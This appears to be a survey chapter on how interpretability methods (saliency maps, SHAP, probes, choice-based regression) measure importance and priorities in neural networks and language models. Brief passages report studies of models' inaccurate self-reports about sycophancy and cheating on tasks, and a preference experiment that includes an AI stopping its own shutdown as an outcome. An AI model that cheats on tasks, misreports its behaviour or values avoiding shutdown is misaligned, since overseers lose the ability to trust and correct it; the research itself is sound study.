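Randomizing layers of the network changed the maps made from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses the gradients at a late layer to score regions of the image. Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM, failed the test because their maps stayed the same on every network and dataset, however many layers were random.

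Guided BackProp computes a gradient but replaces negative slopes with zero as it works backwards through each ReLU. In the braking network at (1, 0.5), the slopes of the output with respect to h1 and h2 are 1 and -3. Guided BackProp drops the -3, so it follows only h1 and gives confidence 3 and closeness 1, although the true slopes are 0 and 4. If randomising the last layer changes its weights from 1 and -3 to 2 and -1, the true slopes become 5 and 3. The Guided BackProp scores become 6 and 2, which are still in the ratio 3 to 1, so a map scaled to a fixed range would look the same. In this small network, random weights whose signs differed from those of the original weights would have changed the ratio.

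With much of the network randomised, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input maps of a bird still showed the bird's shape, because both methods multiply gradients by values from the image. But with the signs of the scores included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that visual inspection is a poor way to judge a map. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 follow-up, found that DeepLIFT and every other method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified also respond to randomisation.

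### Objections to the randomisation test

A saliency map may look the same for a trained network and a random one because of the task rather than the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so even a random network's map could reasonably highlight it. They built tasks in which a correct map had to look different. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit image, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify what had been added. In another, each image contained two objects, and only one determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the object that mattered, and its maps for a trained network differed from its maps for a random one.

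In these tasks, the experimenters know roughly what the right map is, because a network that identifies the added shape with 99% accuracy must be using the shape. But Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye from examples, and finding the right object is a fairly easy test that doesn't show that the scores of individual pixels are accurate.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the test measures change. One common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, contains the factor

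(2·σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of zero, which makes the factor close to zero. A method that outputs pure noise would therefore get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, which may partly explain why they do well.

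Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should sometimes keep some of its features when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers filter out the surface of a lake, no weights in the upper layers can make the output depend on it, so the lake should score zero both before and after randomisation. They randomised the upper layers of the image classifier VGG-16 and found that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation kept many of the same features, such as the outline of a fish. This argument doesn't justify a map that stays the same when every layer is randomised, because then no learned layer remains.

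Guided BackProp did worse than gradients and Integrated Gradients under randomisation, but Binder and colleagues found that it did substantially better in an occlusion test with blurred patches. Someone using only one of these tests to choose a method could easily reject the one that did better on the other.

### Small changes to the input

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the network fixed and made changes to images that were too small for a person to notice and didn't alter the network's label. On 512 correctly classified photographs, they compared the 1,000 most important pixels before and after each change. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel's value by 8, on average less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed the same for gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. Changes designed to disrupt the explanation had a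 much larger effect, although Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disrupt.

The braking network shows how this can happen. The Integrated Gradients and Shapley columns use the baseline (0, 0), and the first score in each pair is for confidence.

| Input | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.51, 0.5) | 2 | 0, 4 | 0, 2 | 0.75, 1.25 |
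| (0.49, 0.5) | 1.97 | 3, 1 | 1.47, 0.5 | 0.735, 1.235 |

The second hidden unit is active only when confidence is greater than closeness, so the two inputs lie on opposite sides of a boundary. The output barely changes across the boundary, but the slopes jump. The Integrated Gradients scores also jump, because the whole line from the baseline to each input lies on the same side as that input. The Shapley values change little because they are calculated from outputs, which change smoothly here. The experiments did not include Shapley values, so they don't show whether this advantage holds for large image networks.

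In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so it can't be fragile in this way. Networks with many inputs are more vulnerable because many tiny changes can add up. Consistent with this, explanations were more robust on the small images of CIFAR-10 than on the larger photographs.

A gradient gives the slope at one input, so if the slopes at two nearby inputs differ, correct gradients must differ too. The fragility comes from the network, and Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the methods are broken. This is a fair defence of the method's faithfulness, but it is little help to a doctor who uses the highlighted part of a scan to decide where to take a biopsy, when an almost identical scan would have highlighted a different part.

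### What a score reveals about changing an input

People often use importance scores to predict what would happen if an input changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that the corresponding eligibility rules had no effect on a measure of patient survival. They prove that such inferences can be unreliable for any method with two properties:

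- The method is complete: its scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear, meaning that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then an input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The Attribution Impossibility uses "complete" in a different sense, to describe a ranking without ties.

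Three networks, each with closeness as its only input, illustrate the problem. Each network's output changes linearly between the values in the table. The actual input is 0.5 and the baseline is -0.5.

| Network | Output at -0.5 | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Effect of a slight increase from 0.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | Output rises | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | Output falls | 1 |
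| C | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | Output rises | -1 |

Each network has only one input, so any complete method must assign that input the whole difference between the network's outputs at 0.5 and -0.5. Networks A and B get the same score but respond in opposite ways when the pedestrian comes slightly nearer. Networks A and C behave identically for every closeness above 0, but their scores have opposite signs.

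Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any behaviour near the actual input and any number, a sufficiently flexible type of model includes one with that behaviour and that number as its score. The proof keeps the network's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function elsewhere, where it still affects the baseline. Linearity extends the argument to networks with many inputs.

Suppose someone uses only the score to decide whether the output would rise or fall. Let the sensitivity and specificity be the guaranteed chances of a correct answer in the two cases. The theorem shows that

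specificity ≤ 1 - sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 50% for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule for reading the score can guarantee a better result, whatever threshold it uses.

This theorem limits what people can infer from importance scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues summarise it as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, but SHAP has both.

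It is also a worst-case result, and the scores would be more useful in practice if training rarely produced networks like B and C. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ - x, where a is drawn at random from a bell curve, the score at x = 1 has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time, given a suitable baseline. They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each.

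To get known right answers to check the scores against, the researchers moved one feature of each chosen example up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then tested whether the scores predicted which direction raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

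The experiments give stronger evidence than the theorem does about the networks people actually train. But both questions concern small changes, which suits methods that look only at the network's behaviour near the input. The experiments do not test how well SHAP does what its formula is designed to do, which is to divide the difference between this output and the average output among the input features.

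The theorem does not apply to some uses of scores. Attributions for linear models remain informative, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a small enough change in an input. Their result also leaves open whether extra knowledge about the network or its training data could make SHAP's scores informative.

### Scores for inputs that cannot matter

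Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compare Shapley values with a logic-based definition of relevance. They look for sets of inputs whose actual values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take, and keep only the sets that would lose this guarantee if any input were removed. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one of these sets.

When confidence is -1, the braking network outputs zero at every closeness, so at (-1, 0.5) confidence alone guarantees the output and closeness is irrelevant. But with the four points (±1, ±0.5) as the background, the Shapley values are -0.5 for confidence and 0.5 for closeness, which gives the irrelevant input a score of the same magnitude as the relevant one.

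*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example of a worse error. The model has two features, each either 0 or 1, and the researchers want to explain why it outputs 1 at (1, 1).

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | -0.5 |

When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 regardless of feature 2, so only feature 1 is relevant. The average output over all four rows is 0.75. Learning that feature 1 is 1 raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, but learning it after learning that feature 2 is 1 lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These changes of 0.25 and -0.25 cancel, so feature 1 has a Shapley value of zero even though it determines the output. Feature 2 raises the expected output by 0.5 if it comes first and by nothing if it comes second, so it has a Shapley value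 of 0.25 even though it can't change the output.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, so better estimation would not help. The paper leaves open how often such functions occur, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust SHAP on real data.

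Whether these scores are errors also depends on what "importance" means. For the braking network, the scores of -0.5 and 0.5 correctly show that the unreliable sensor cancelled the pedestrian's effect. But an engineer would be wrong to read the score of 0.5 as a sign that moving the pedestrian would change the output.

The critics propose keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value given to each set of inputs. *The Explanation Game* (2025) presents such a score as a solution to all the problems they had reported. One simple version gives a set the value 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it doesn't. In the example above, feature 1 then scores 1 and feature 2 scores 0.

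Such scores measure relevance directly, but they can take a lot of computation, because proving that a set of inputs guarantees a prediction means reasoning about every possible value of the other inputs. For a numerical output, one must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction. The guarantee has to hold for combinations of inputs that would never occur in practice, so a single unrealistic exception can make a feature count as relevant.

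### Untrained networks as a control

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that saliency maps and several other interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It compares this problem to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it made so many comparisons that some appeared significant by chance.

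The paper proposes using random networks as a control. Researchers choose a measure of how well an explanation fits, then calculate it for the trained network and for B randomised copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

For example, if 3 out of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, then p = 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to reach a p-value just below 0.05 if none of them matches or beats the trained one.

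The paper's own experiments tested probes rather than importance scores. A probe is a simple model trained to predict some property, such as whether a film review is positive, from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model, identified the sentiment of reviews much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the random networks. In a third experiment, probes on a small language model called Pythia-160M predicted the coordinates of places from their names. Probes on the final layers clearly beat the control, which shows that some probes can pass the test.

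Probes can succeed on random networks because the words themselves carry information, and some of it remains after passing through random layers. Comparing a probe with guessing therefore counts structure that was already in the input as something the network learned.

The paper suggests measuring how well importance scores correlate with the effects of real interventions, then comparing the results for trained and random networks. This comparison can show whether a finding depends on what the network learned, but a separate test is needed to show whether the scores are faithful. A random network also computes a function, and its gradients correctly describe the slopes of that function. A perfectly faithful method could therefore do equally well on both networks, and the comparison would find no significant difference.

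According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well. The paper recommends that researchers state which question an explanation answers, report their uncertainty, and describe the alternatives the evidence can't rule out. It also says that people can manipulate attributions without changing a network's predictions, so scores supplied by a model's owner may be deliberately misleading.

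### Checking scores by intervention

Defenders of importance scores can reply that each score measures something narrow, and that one can often check it by changing the input and running the network again. At (1, 0.5), the braking network's gradient for closeness is 4, so raising closeness by 0.1 should raise the output by 0.4. Running the network at (1, 0.6) gives 2.4, up from 2, as predicted.

Other scores are harder to check this way. With the baseline (-1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives confidence a score of 1.23 and closeness a score of 0.77. Returning either input or both to baseline reduces the output by 2. The reduction from returning both matches the sum of the scores, but no single intervention corresponds to 1.23, which comes from a rule for dividing the total between the inputs. Running the network with a lower confidence is a more direct way to find out how a less reliable sensor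 would affect the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this direct approach, and calculate how many runs it takes to detect whether a network is sensitive to a feature. If the runs use random values of the feature, the chance of detecting an effect is at least

1 - (1 - 2ε/(L·δ))ⁿ

where δ is how far the feature may move, ε is the smallest change in output that matters, L is the steepest slope the network can have and n is the number of runs. Suppose the feature may move by 0.05, an output change of 0.01 matters and the steepest slope is 1. Each run then has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, and five runs have a 92% chance.

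When several features can change together, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs would give a detection rate above 90% with no false alarms. That is feasible for a small network and a specific suspicion, but nobody could check every combination of pixels in a photograph this way.

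## From importance to priority

The scores discussed so far measure how much an input affects a network's output. A priority instead describes which of two considerations a system favours when they conflict, and by how much. An input can have low global importance and still override everything else whenever it appears.

### Rare hazards and strict orderings

Suppose a network decides whether a car should slow down by computing

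score = 100·(child near the road) - 2·(passenger in a hurry)

Each input is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and the car slows down when the score is positive. A child is near the road in one moment out of 10,000, the passenger is in a hurry half the time, and the two conditions are independent. When both hold, the child outweighs the hurry by 50 to 1.

An input that equals 1 with probability p and changes the output by e contributes e²·p·(1 - p) to the output's variance. For the child, this is 10,000·0.0001·0.9999, or almost exactly 1. For the hurry, it is 4·0.5·0.5 = 1.

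| Measure | Child | Hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Effect when present | 100 | -2 |
| Probability | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to variance | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance, if the scores are exactly right | 2 | 2 |
| Average size of the SHAP value | 0.02 | 1 |

The two inputs are equally important by variance and by permutation importance. The average SHAP value makes the hurry 50 times as important as the child, the exact reverse of the priority, because it averages the sizes of the effects without squaring them, so rare, large effects count less. Real data may also contain no child at all. The chance of this is 90% in a log of 1,000 moments, and both permutation importance and the average SHAP value are then zero for that input.

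These scores are correct, since a child near the road rarely affects what this car does. But someone who wants to know what the car would do if a child appeared has to examine that case, for example with a local score. For a moment when both conditions hold, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the Shapley values of 100 and -2 recover the priority.

Two numbers are enough here because the two effects are added together. Under a strict reading of "safety before speed", the system picks the safer option and compares speeds only if the options are equally safe. If the second input in the formula counted hurried passengers, 51 of them would outweigh one child, but under a strict ordering no number of them would. The effect of speed then depends on whether the options differ in safety, and one weight per input can't express that interaction.

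A large weight can have the same effect as a strict ordering over a limited range. If speed ratings run from 0 to 10 and safety ratings are whole numbers, a weight of 11 on safety and 1 on speed always ranks the safer route first. But if one route can be safer than another by only 0.001, the weight on safety has to exceed 10,000, and even smaller differences would require a larger weight still.

### Estimating priorities from choices

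Researchers can find out what a system favours by having it choose between conflicting options many times, then working out which weights would produce those choices. These attribute weights describe how much each attribute of an option counts towards the decision, and are not parameters of the network. The same method works on people.

The usual tool is logistic regression, which models the probability of choosing option A over option B as

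P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(-D)), where D = Σ β_i·d_i

Here β_i is the weight of attribute i, and d_i is the amount by which A exceeds B on that attribute, as a fraction of the attribute's range. The software searches for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose it finds a weight of 3 for safety and 1 for speed. If route A is safer by half the range and route B is faster by the whole range, then D = 3·0.5 - 1·1 = 0.5, and the system should choose A about 62% of the time.

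Because experimenters decide which options to present, they can put a hazard in every choice, however rare it is on the road. The weight on safety then no longer depends on how often hazards occur, but it still depends on the range of safety levels. Doubling that range doubles the weight, even if the system would make all the same choices. The options also have to conflict. If the safer route were always faster to the same degree, the choices would not show how the system trades safety for speed. And if a system never makes a mistake in following its rule, ever larger weights fit its choices better, so only their relative sizes are meaningful. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, therefore penalize large weights and rescale the result so that the largest weight is 100. They also fit the probability the model gives each answer instead of its choice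 alone, since a choice made with 98% probability reveals more about the model's preferences than one made with 52%.

A second approach measures the average effect of changing one factor. In a conjoint experiment, people or models choose between profiles whose attributes vary at random. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the average marginal component effect, or AMCE, as the average change in the probability of choosing a profile when one attribute changes from a reference level to another and the rest stay fixed:

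AMCE = average over a of [ P(chosen | new level, a) - P(chosen | reference level, a) ]

where a stands for the values of all the other attributes. Randomisation makes this easy to estimate, as the difference between how often profiles with the new level win and how often profiles with the reference level win.

An average like this can hide an interaction. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that an AMCE close to zero shows only that a factor has a weak effect on average. The braking network is an extreme case. The table shows how much its output changes when one input changes and the other stays fixed, using the four points (±1, ±0.5).

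| Change | Effect in one case | Effect in the other case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness from -0.5 to 0.5 | 4 (confidence 1) | 0 (confidence -1) | 2 |
| Confidence from -1 to 1 | 2 (closeness 0.5) | -2 (closeness -0.5) | 0 |

Confidence has an average effect of zero, although it determines whether closeness has any effect. The average effects also depend on which outcome we record. The car presses the brake at only one of the four points, (1, 0.5), so if we record only whether it brakes, both inputs have an average effect of 0.5.

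*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) notes that an AMCE averages over people in a way that mixes the direction of their preferences with their intensity, so it can have the opposite sign from the majority's preference. For example, if a feature makes 60% of people 10 percentage points more likely to choose an option and the other 40% of them 50 points less likely, the average effect is -14 points. The study adds that comparing two AMCEs does not show how much of one attribute a decision-maker would give up for another (the rate of substitution).

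Even a full description of a system's choices may not reveal its priorities. At a closeness of 0.5, the braking network starts to brake for a pedestrian once confidence rises above -1/6. Suppose that a confidence of -1 means certainly no pedestrian and 1 means certainly a pedestrian, with probability rising evenly in between. The car then starts to brake when the chance of a real pedestrian is 5/12, or about 42%. A driver who minimised expected harm would do the same if a collision were only 1.4 times as bad as a needless stop. But if a confidence of -1/6 meant a 10% chance of a real pedestrian, the same behaviour would imply that a collision was nine times as bad. The severity of these outcomes is not an input to the network, so nobody can vary it and see how the choice changes.

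### A network trained on moral dilemmas

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million decisions on whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Its dilemmas set considerations against each other, such as saving more lives against saving younger ones, so researchers also use them to compare AI systems with people. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) computed AMCEs for nine factors, including age, species and obeying the crossing signal, in 75 language model configurations. The distance between a model's nine AMCEs and the human ones fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size. This distance does not show which priorities differ, and two models can be equally far from people in opposite directions.

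Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, used the human decisions to train a transformer small enough to study in detail. It has about 104,000 parameters and two layers, each with two attention heads. Its input is 46 tokens, one for each of 23 character types in each of the dilemma's two groups. Every token has an embedding of 64 numbers: 32 for the type of character, 16 for how many there are and 16 for which group they belong to. The output is the probability of favouring one group over the other. Goel and colleagues run each dilemma with the groups in both orders and average the results, so that the order of the groups doesn't matter.

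The network predicted 77.1% of human decisions on scenarios that were not in its training data. A version with more heads and a third layer reached 77.5%, but Goel and colleagues kept the smaller one because it was easier to analyse.

To estimate the network's priorities, the researchers generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and recorded its outputs. For each character type, they used linear regression to estimate how much the character's presence in a group changes the probability that the network favours that group, adjusting for the sizes of both groups.

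| Character | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Pregnant woman | +0.12 |
| Stroller | +0.11 |
| Girl | +0.09 |
| Boy | +0.08 |
| Man, woman | -0.01 to -0.02 |
| Homeless person | -0.04 |
| Cat | -0.05 |
| Old woman | -0.06 |
| Criminal | -0.10 |

Goel and colleagues describe this as a "stark moral hierarchy". The regression compares groups of the same size, so a group with an old woman in it has one fewer of somebody else, and the effect of -0.06 compares her with the average replacement. It does not mean that the network would choose to let an extra old woman die. The effects are also averages over many mixed groups, so the table does not show that the network would save a cat over an old woman in a dilemma with one cat on one side and one old woman on the other.

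Goel and colleagues then looked for the places in the network where its biases arise. They built contrasting scenarios, such as criminals against law-abiding people, and gave each attention head the score

(variance of its attention weights) × |correlation of its attention weights with the bias|

where the bias is the strength of the network's preference for the privileged group. The bias against criminals appeared almost entirely in the first layer, with a total score of 0.013, and the bias towards humans over animals mainly in the second, also with 0.013. Biases about age and social role were spread over both layers. Goel and colleagues infer that the first layer detects attributes of individual characters and the second compares the groups.

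That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is correlational, and a head's attention can vary with a bias without causing it. Goel and colleagues suggest altering one head in the first layer to reduce the bias against criminals. This would test the claim, but they don't report trying it. Attention weights are also activations, so this analysis required running the network. The result may not hold after retraining, because the two heads in a layer are interchangeable, like hidden units, and an equally accurate network could divide the work between its layers differently.

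In the last experiment, Goel and colleagues did intervene. They first estimated a moral weight for each character from the network's own choices between pairs, setting the weight of a man at 1. They then added up the weights on each side of a dilemma and predicted that the network would choose the side with the higher total. This score correctly predicted the network's choice in 92.1% of 350,000 test dilemmas, compared with 77.7% for always guessing the more common answer. Next, they searched the 256 neurons of the second layer's feed-forward block for a circuit, a small group of neurons that computes the score.

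The combined output of 45 neurons was enough to recover the score's prediction about 95% of the time. But removing these neurons lowered agreement by only 1.2 percentage points, or 8.3% of the 14.4-point margin over guessing. Removing random groups of 45 neurons had almost no effect, so these neurons do contribute something. Most of the hierarchy survived without them, though, either because other parts of the network carry the score or because they can compensate. So a group of neurons can contain nearly all the information about a priority and still have little influence on the decision.

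Most of this study's findings came from the network's choices rather than its learned weights. The table of characters and the moral weights that guided the search inside the network both came from its outputs. Using 23 numbers estimated from choices, the researchers predicted 92% of the network's decisions, while their search through its 104,000 parameters located a small part of the cause. The internal analysis could still become useful for repairs, since removing one bias while keeping everything else requires knowing where it is.

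Importance scores for a single decision were less helpful. For a dilemma with three men on one side and three criminals on the other, Goel and colleagues used attention weights and gradients to divide credit for the decision among the 46 tokens. The criminals received 0.27, which fits the hierarchy. But the tokens for male and female doctors received 0.03 each, three times as much as the men, although the dilemma included no doctors.

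### The network or its training data

Goel and colleagues trained the network to imitate people, so the hierarchy may reflect the people more than the network. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, had already analysed the same experiment's decisions in which both groups were pedestrians, about 15 million in total. They started with a logistic regression whose 22 parameters were a value for each type of character and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally.

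| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression with 22 parameters | 75.6% |
| The same with added rules and interactions | 76.8% |
| Neural network with over 3,000 parameters | 76.8% |
| Always giving the majority's answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is a ceiling on accuracy, because people disagree about the same dilemma. Goel and colleagues used a different part of the data, so their 77.1% isn't directly comparable, but both studies suggest that a short list of attribute weights captures most of what a network can learn from these decisions. The hierarchy comes from the human choices, so other networks trained on them to a similar accuracy should show much the same hierarchy.

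Agrawal and colleagues also found where attribute weights fail. In one type of dilemma, the car would hit a person crossing illegally unless it swerved and hit an animal crossing legally. The logistic regression added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for crossing illegally, and the total exceeded the difference in value between the person and the animal. In the dilemma with the largest gap, it predicted that 70% of participants would let the person die. Only 30% did, and the neural network predicted 27%. People seemed to follow a nearly strict ordering, humans before animals, regardless of other considerations. Once Agrawal and colleagues added this rule and others like it to the regression, its performance began to approach the network's.

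The ordering had an exception. The improved model made errors when criminals faced animals, so Agrawal and colleagues ran a new experiment with choices between a person and a dog. Participants saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people. A table of average effects would show that criminals rank low, but not that they had lost a protection that other people keep even when they break the law.

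Agrawal and colleagues needed the neural network to make these discoveries, but they did not read its weights. They compared its predictions with those of the simpler model and looked for a pattern in the dilemmas where the two disagreed most. With millions of decisions, they argue, this works better than comparing the simple model with the raw data, because the largest differences there are often noise. In the dilemma where the raw data differed most from the simple model, 99% of participants chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats, while in 44 similar dilemmas at most 25.5% chose to kill the humans.

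Priorities that a network learns from its training data are still its own in the sense that matters for safety, because a car running the network would act on them. To distinguish priorities already present in the human decisions from those introduced by training, one could estimate each character's effect on the human decisions and on the network's, then attribute any difference to training. Goel and colleagues did not make this comparison. Their network also imitates the decisions of many people, so its hierarchy may not match the priorities of any one participant.

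### Preferences planted in language models

With human data, nobody knows the true priorities in advance. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, solved this by training known preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI language models from 2024. They invented 100 choosers, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between condos. The options differed on five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height, and each chooser had a random weight between -100 and 100 for each attribute. The researchers used these weights to generate 50 choices per chooser and trained the models further on the resulting 5,000 examples, which did not include the weights themselves.

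Each model then made 50 new choices for every chooser, and Plunkett and colleagues estimated its attribute weights by logistic regression. The estimates correlated with the planted weights at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. This is strong evidence that choices can reveal a language model's priorities without inspecting its parameters. The test was favourable, however, because the planted preferences were weighted sums, which is the form the regression assumes. A planted strict ordering would have been harder to recover.

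Plunkett and colleagues also asked the models to report how heavily they weighted each attribute. Each request came in a separate conversation, so a model could not infer the weights from its earlier choices. The models could not infer much from common sense either, since a chooser was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

| Correlation between reported and estimated weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
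|---|---|---|
| Original models, without the planted preferences | .10 | -.01 |
| After planting the preferences | .54 | .50 |
| After training on accurate reports as well | .74 | .75 |

For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the choosers and tested them on the other half. A correlation of .5 means the reports account for about 25% of the variation in the estimated weights, and one of .75 for about 56%. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people reporting their own weights is about .80.

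A third experiment tested whether this training had taught the models only to recite planted preferences. It used 100 choosers who had not appeared in any training, so the models had to rely on their existing ideas about, say, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. Training on accurate reports improved the models' reports about these unplanted preferences too, raising the correlation between reported and estimated weights from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini. Common sense could explain part of this accuracy, though, because a model can use what it has learned about Jean Valjean both to choose for him and to report on those choices.

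Atkinson and colleagues repeated the planting experiment on Qwen3, a family of models whose parameters are public, and examined the models' internals. They trained adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model while its original weights stay fixed. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, made accurate choices long before it produced accurate reports.

| Training steps | Estimated weights against planted weights | Reported weights against estimated weights |
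|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | .82 | .25 |
| 3,000 | .92 | .83 |

Two versions of a model can thus make similar choices even though only one describes them well. To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapters layer by layer. The later version lost its preferences when they removed adapters five or six layers earlier in the network than in the first version. This suggests that training had moved the preferences to where the parts of the network that put things into words could use them. They tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter model that normally reported its weights poorly. Its reports became much more accurate when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers.

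Atkinson and colleagues then asked whether someone could tell that a model's reports were accurate without checking the reports themselves. For 32 pairs of models, they scored how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and how much it contributed to reporting, then measured the similarity between the two sets of scores. The similarity averaged 0.34 for models that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that didn't. The two groups overlapped, so the method can't yet classify an individual model, and the researchers note that low similarity is only weak evidence against a report.

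In this case, the weights gave evidence about whether a model's choices and its reports have a common source, which the choices alone could not provide. The preferences themselves still came from logistic regression.

### Doubts about self-reports

Plunkett and colleagues did not claim that the models had introspected. They noted that training on the choices could have taught the models, as a side effect, to describe themselves correctly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) generalize this objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*. They argue that an introspective report must depend on internal states that can't be inferred from the input, and must come from a representation of those states as the model's own. They call the planting study the most carefully controlled positive result in this field and accept that it largely meets the first condition. They consider the second still open, because a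 model may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings" and retrieved it when asked.

They add that the attribute weights are hidden only from someone who sees a single conversation. Anyone who can collect many choices can estimate the weights by regression, as the researchers did, and doesn't need the report.

Singh and colleagues also examined other evidence for introspection, including the ability of some models to tell when a researcher has altered their activations. When the researchers left the activations alone and instead prompted the models to obsess about a topic, two of the models still often reported altered activations. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, studied a harder task, in which a model must identify which of nine sentences had its activations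 altered. Early in training, when the model was still guessing, a simple linear classifier could read the answer from the activations with 98.3% accuracy. The finished model reached 89.6%. This shows that the model can report a trace that is easy to find, but not that it can report on its computation in general. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, traced reports of this kind to two small groups of attention heads. One group affects whether a model reports a change, and the other affects where it reports the change.

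For someone who wants to know a system's priorities, the accuracy of its report matters more than how the system produced it. A report about Macbeth's taste in ceilings is useful if it is true, even if the system is recalling a stored fact. The mechanism becomes important when nobody can check the report, for instance because the conflict is too rare or dangerous to test.

Models' self-reports are less accurate outside the planted setting. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with their measured behaviour on tests of traits such as sycophancy and cheating on tasks, and found an average correlation of only 0.04. When models saw a record of their past behaviour, the correlation rose to 0.19, but an outside analyst with the same record reached 0.28. *Don't Ask* (2026) cites similar findings about personality questionnaires, on which models give stable,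 human-like answers that do not match what they do. The planting studies mostly asked about simple preferences that the models had just been trained to follow, which is probably close to the best case for a self-report.

### Priorities in different contexts

An estimate of a system's priorities is more useful if it still holds when the situation changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such estimates hold, using over 1.2 million choices by five language models. They presented the same choices in five contexts: with no stated task, and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. One experiment used 50 outcomes, such as saving a life in a given region, receiving $1 million, or stopping the AI's own shutdown.

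They summarised each model's choices with a Thurstonian model, which gives every outcome an average utility μ and an amount of random variation σ. The probability of preferring A to B is

P(A over B) = Φ( (μ_A - μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the utilities are 2 and 1 and both σ values are 0.5, the model should prefer A about 92% of the time. Dividing one utility by another gives an exchange rate, such as how many dollars are worth one life. For this, the scale needs a zero, and Trhlik and colleagues assigned it to the outcome "no change".

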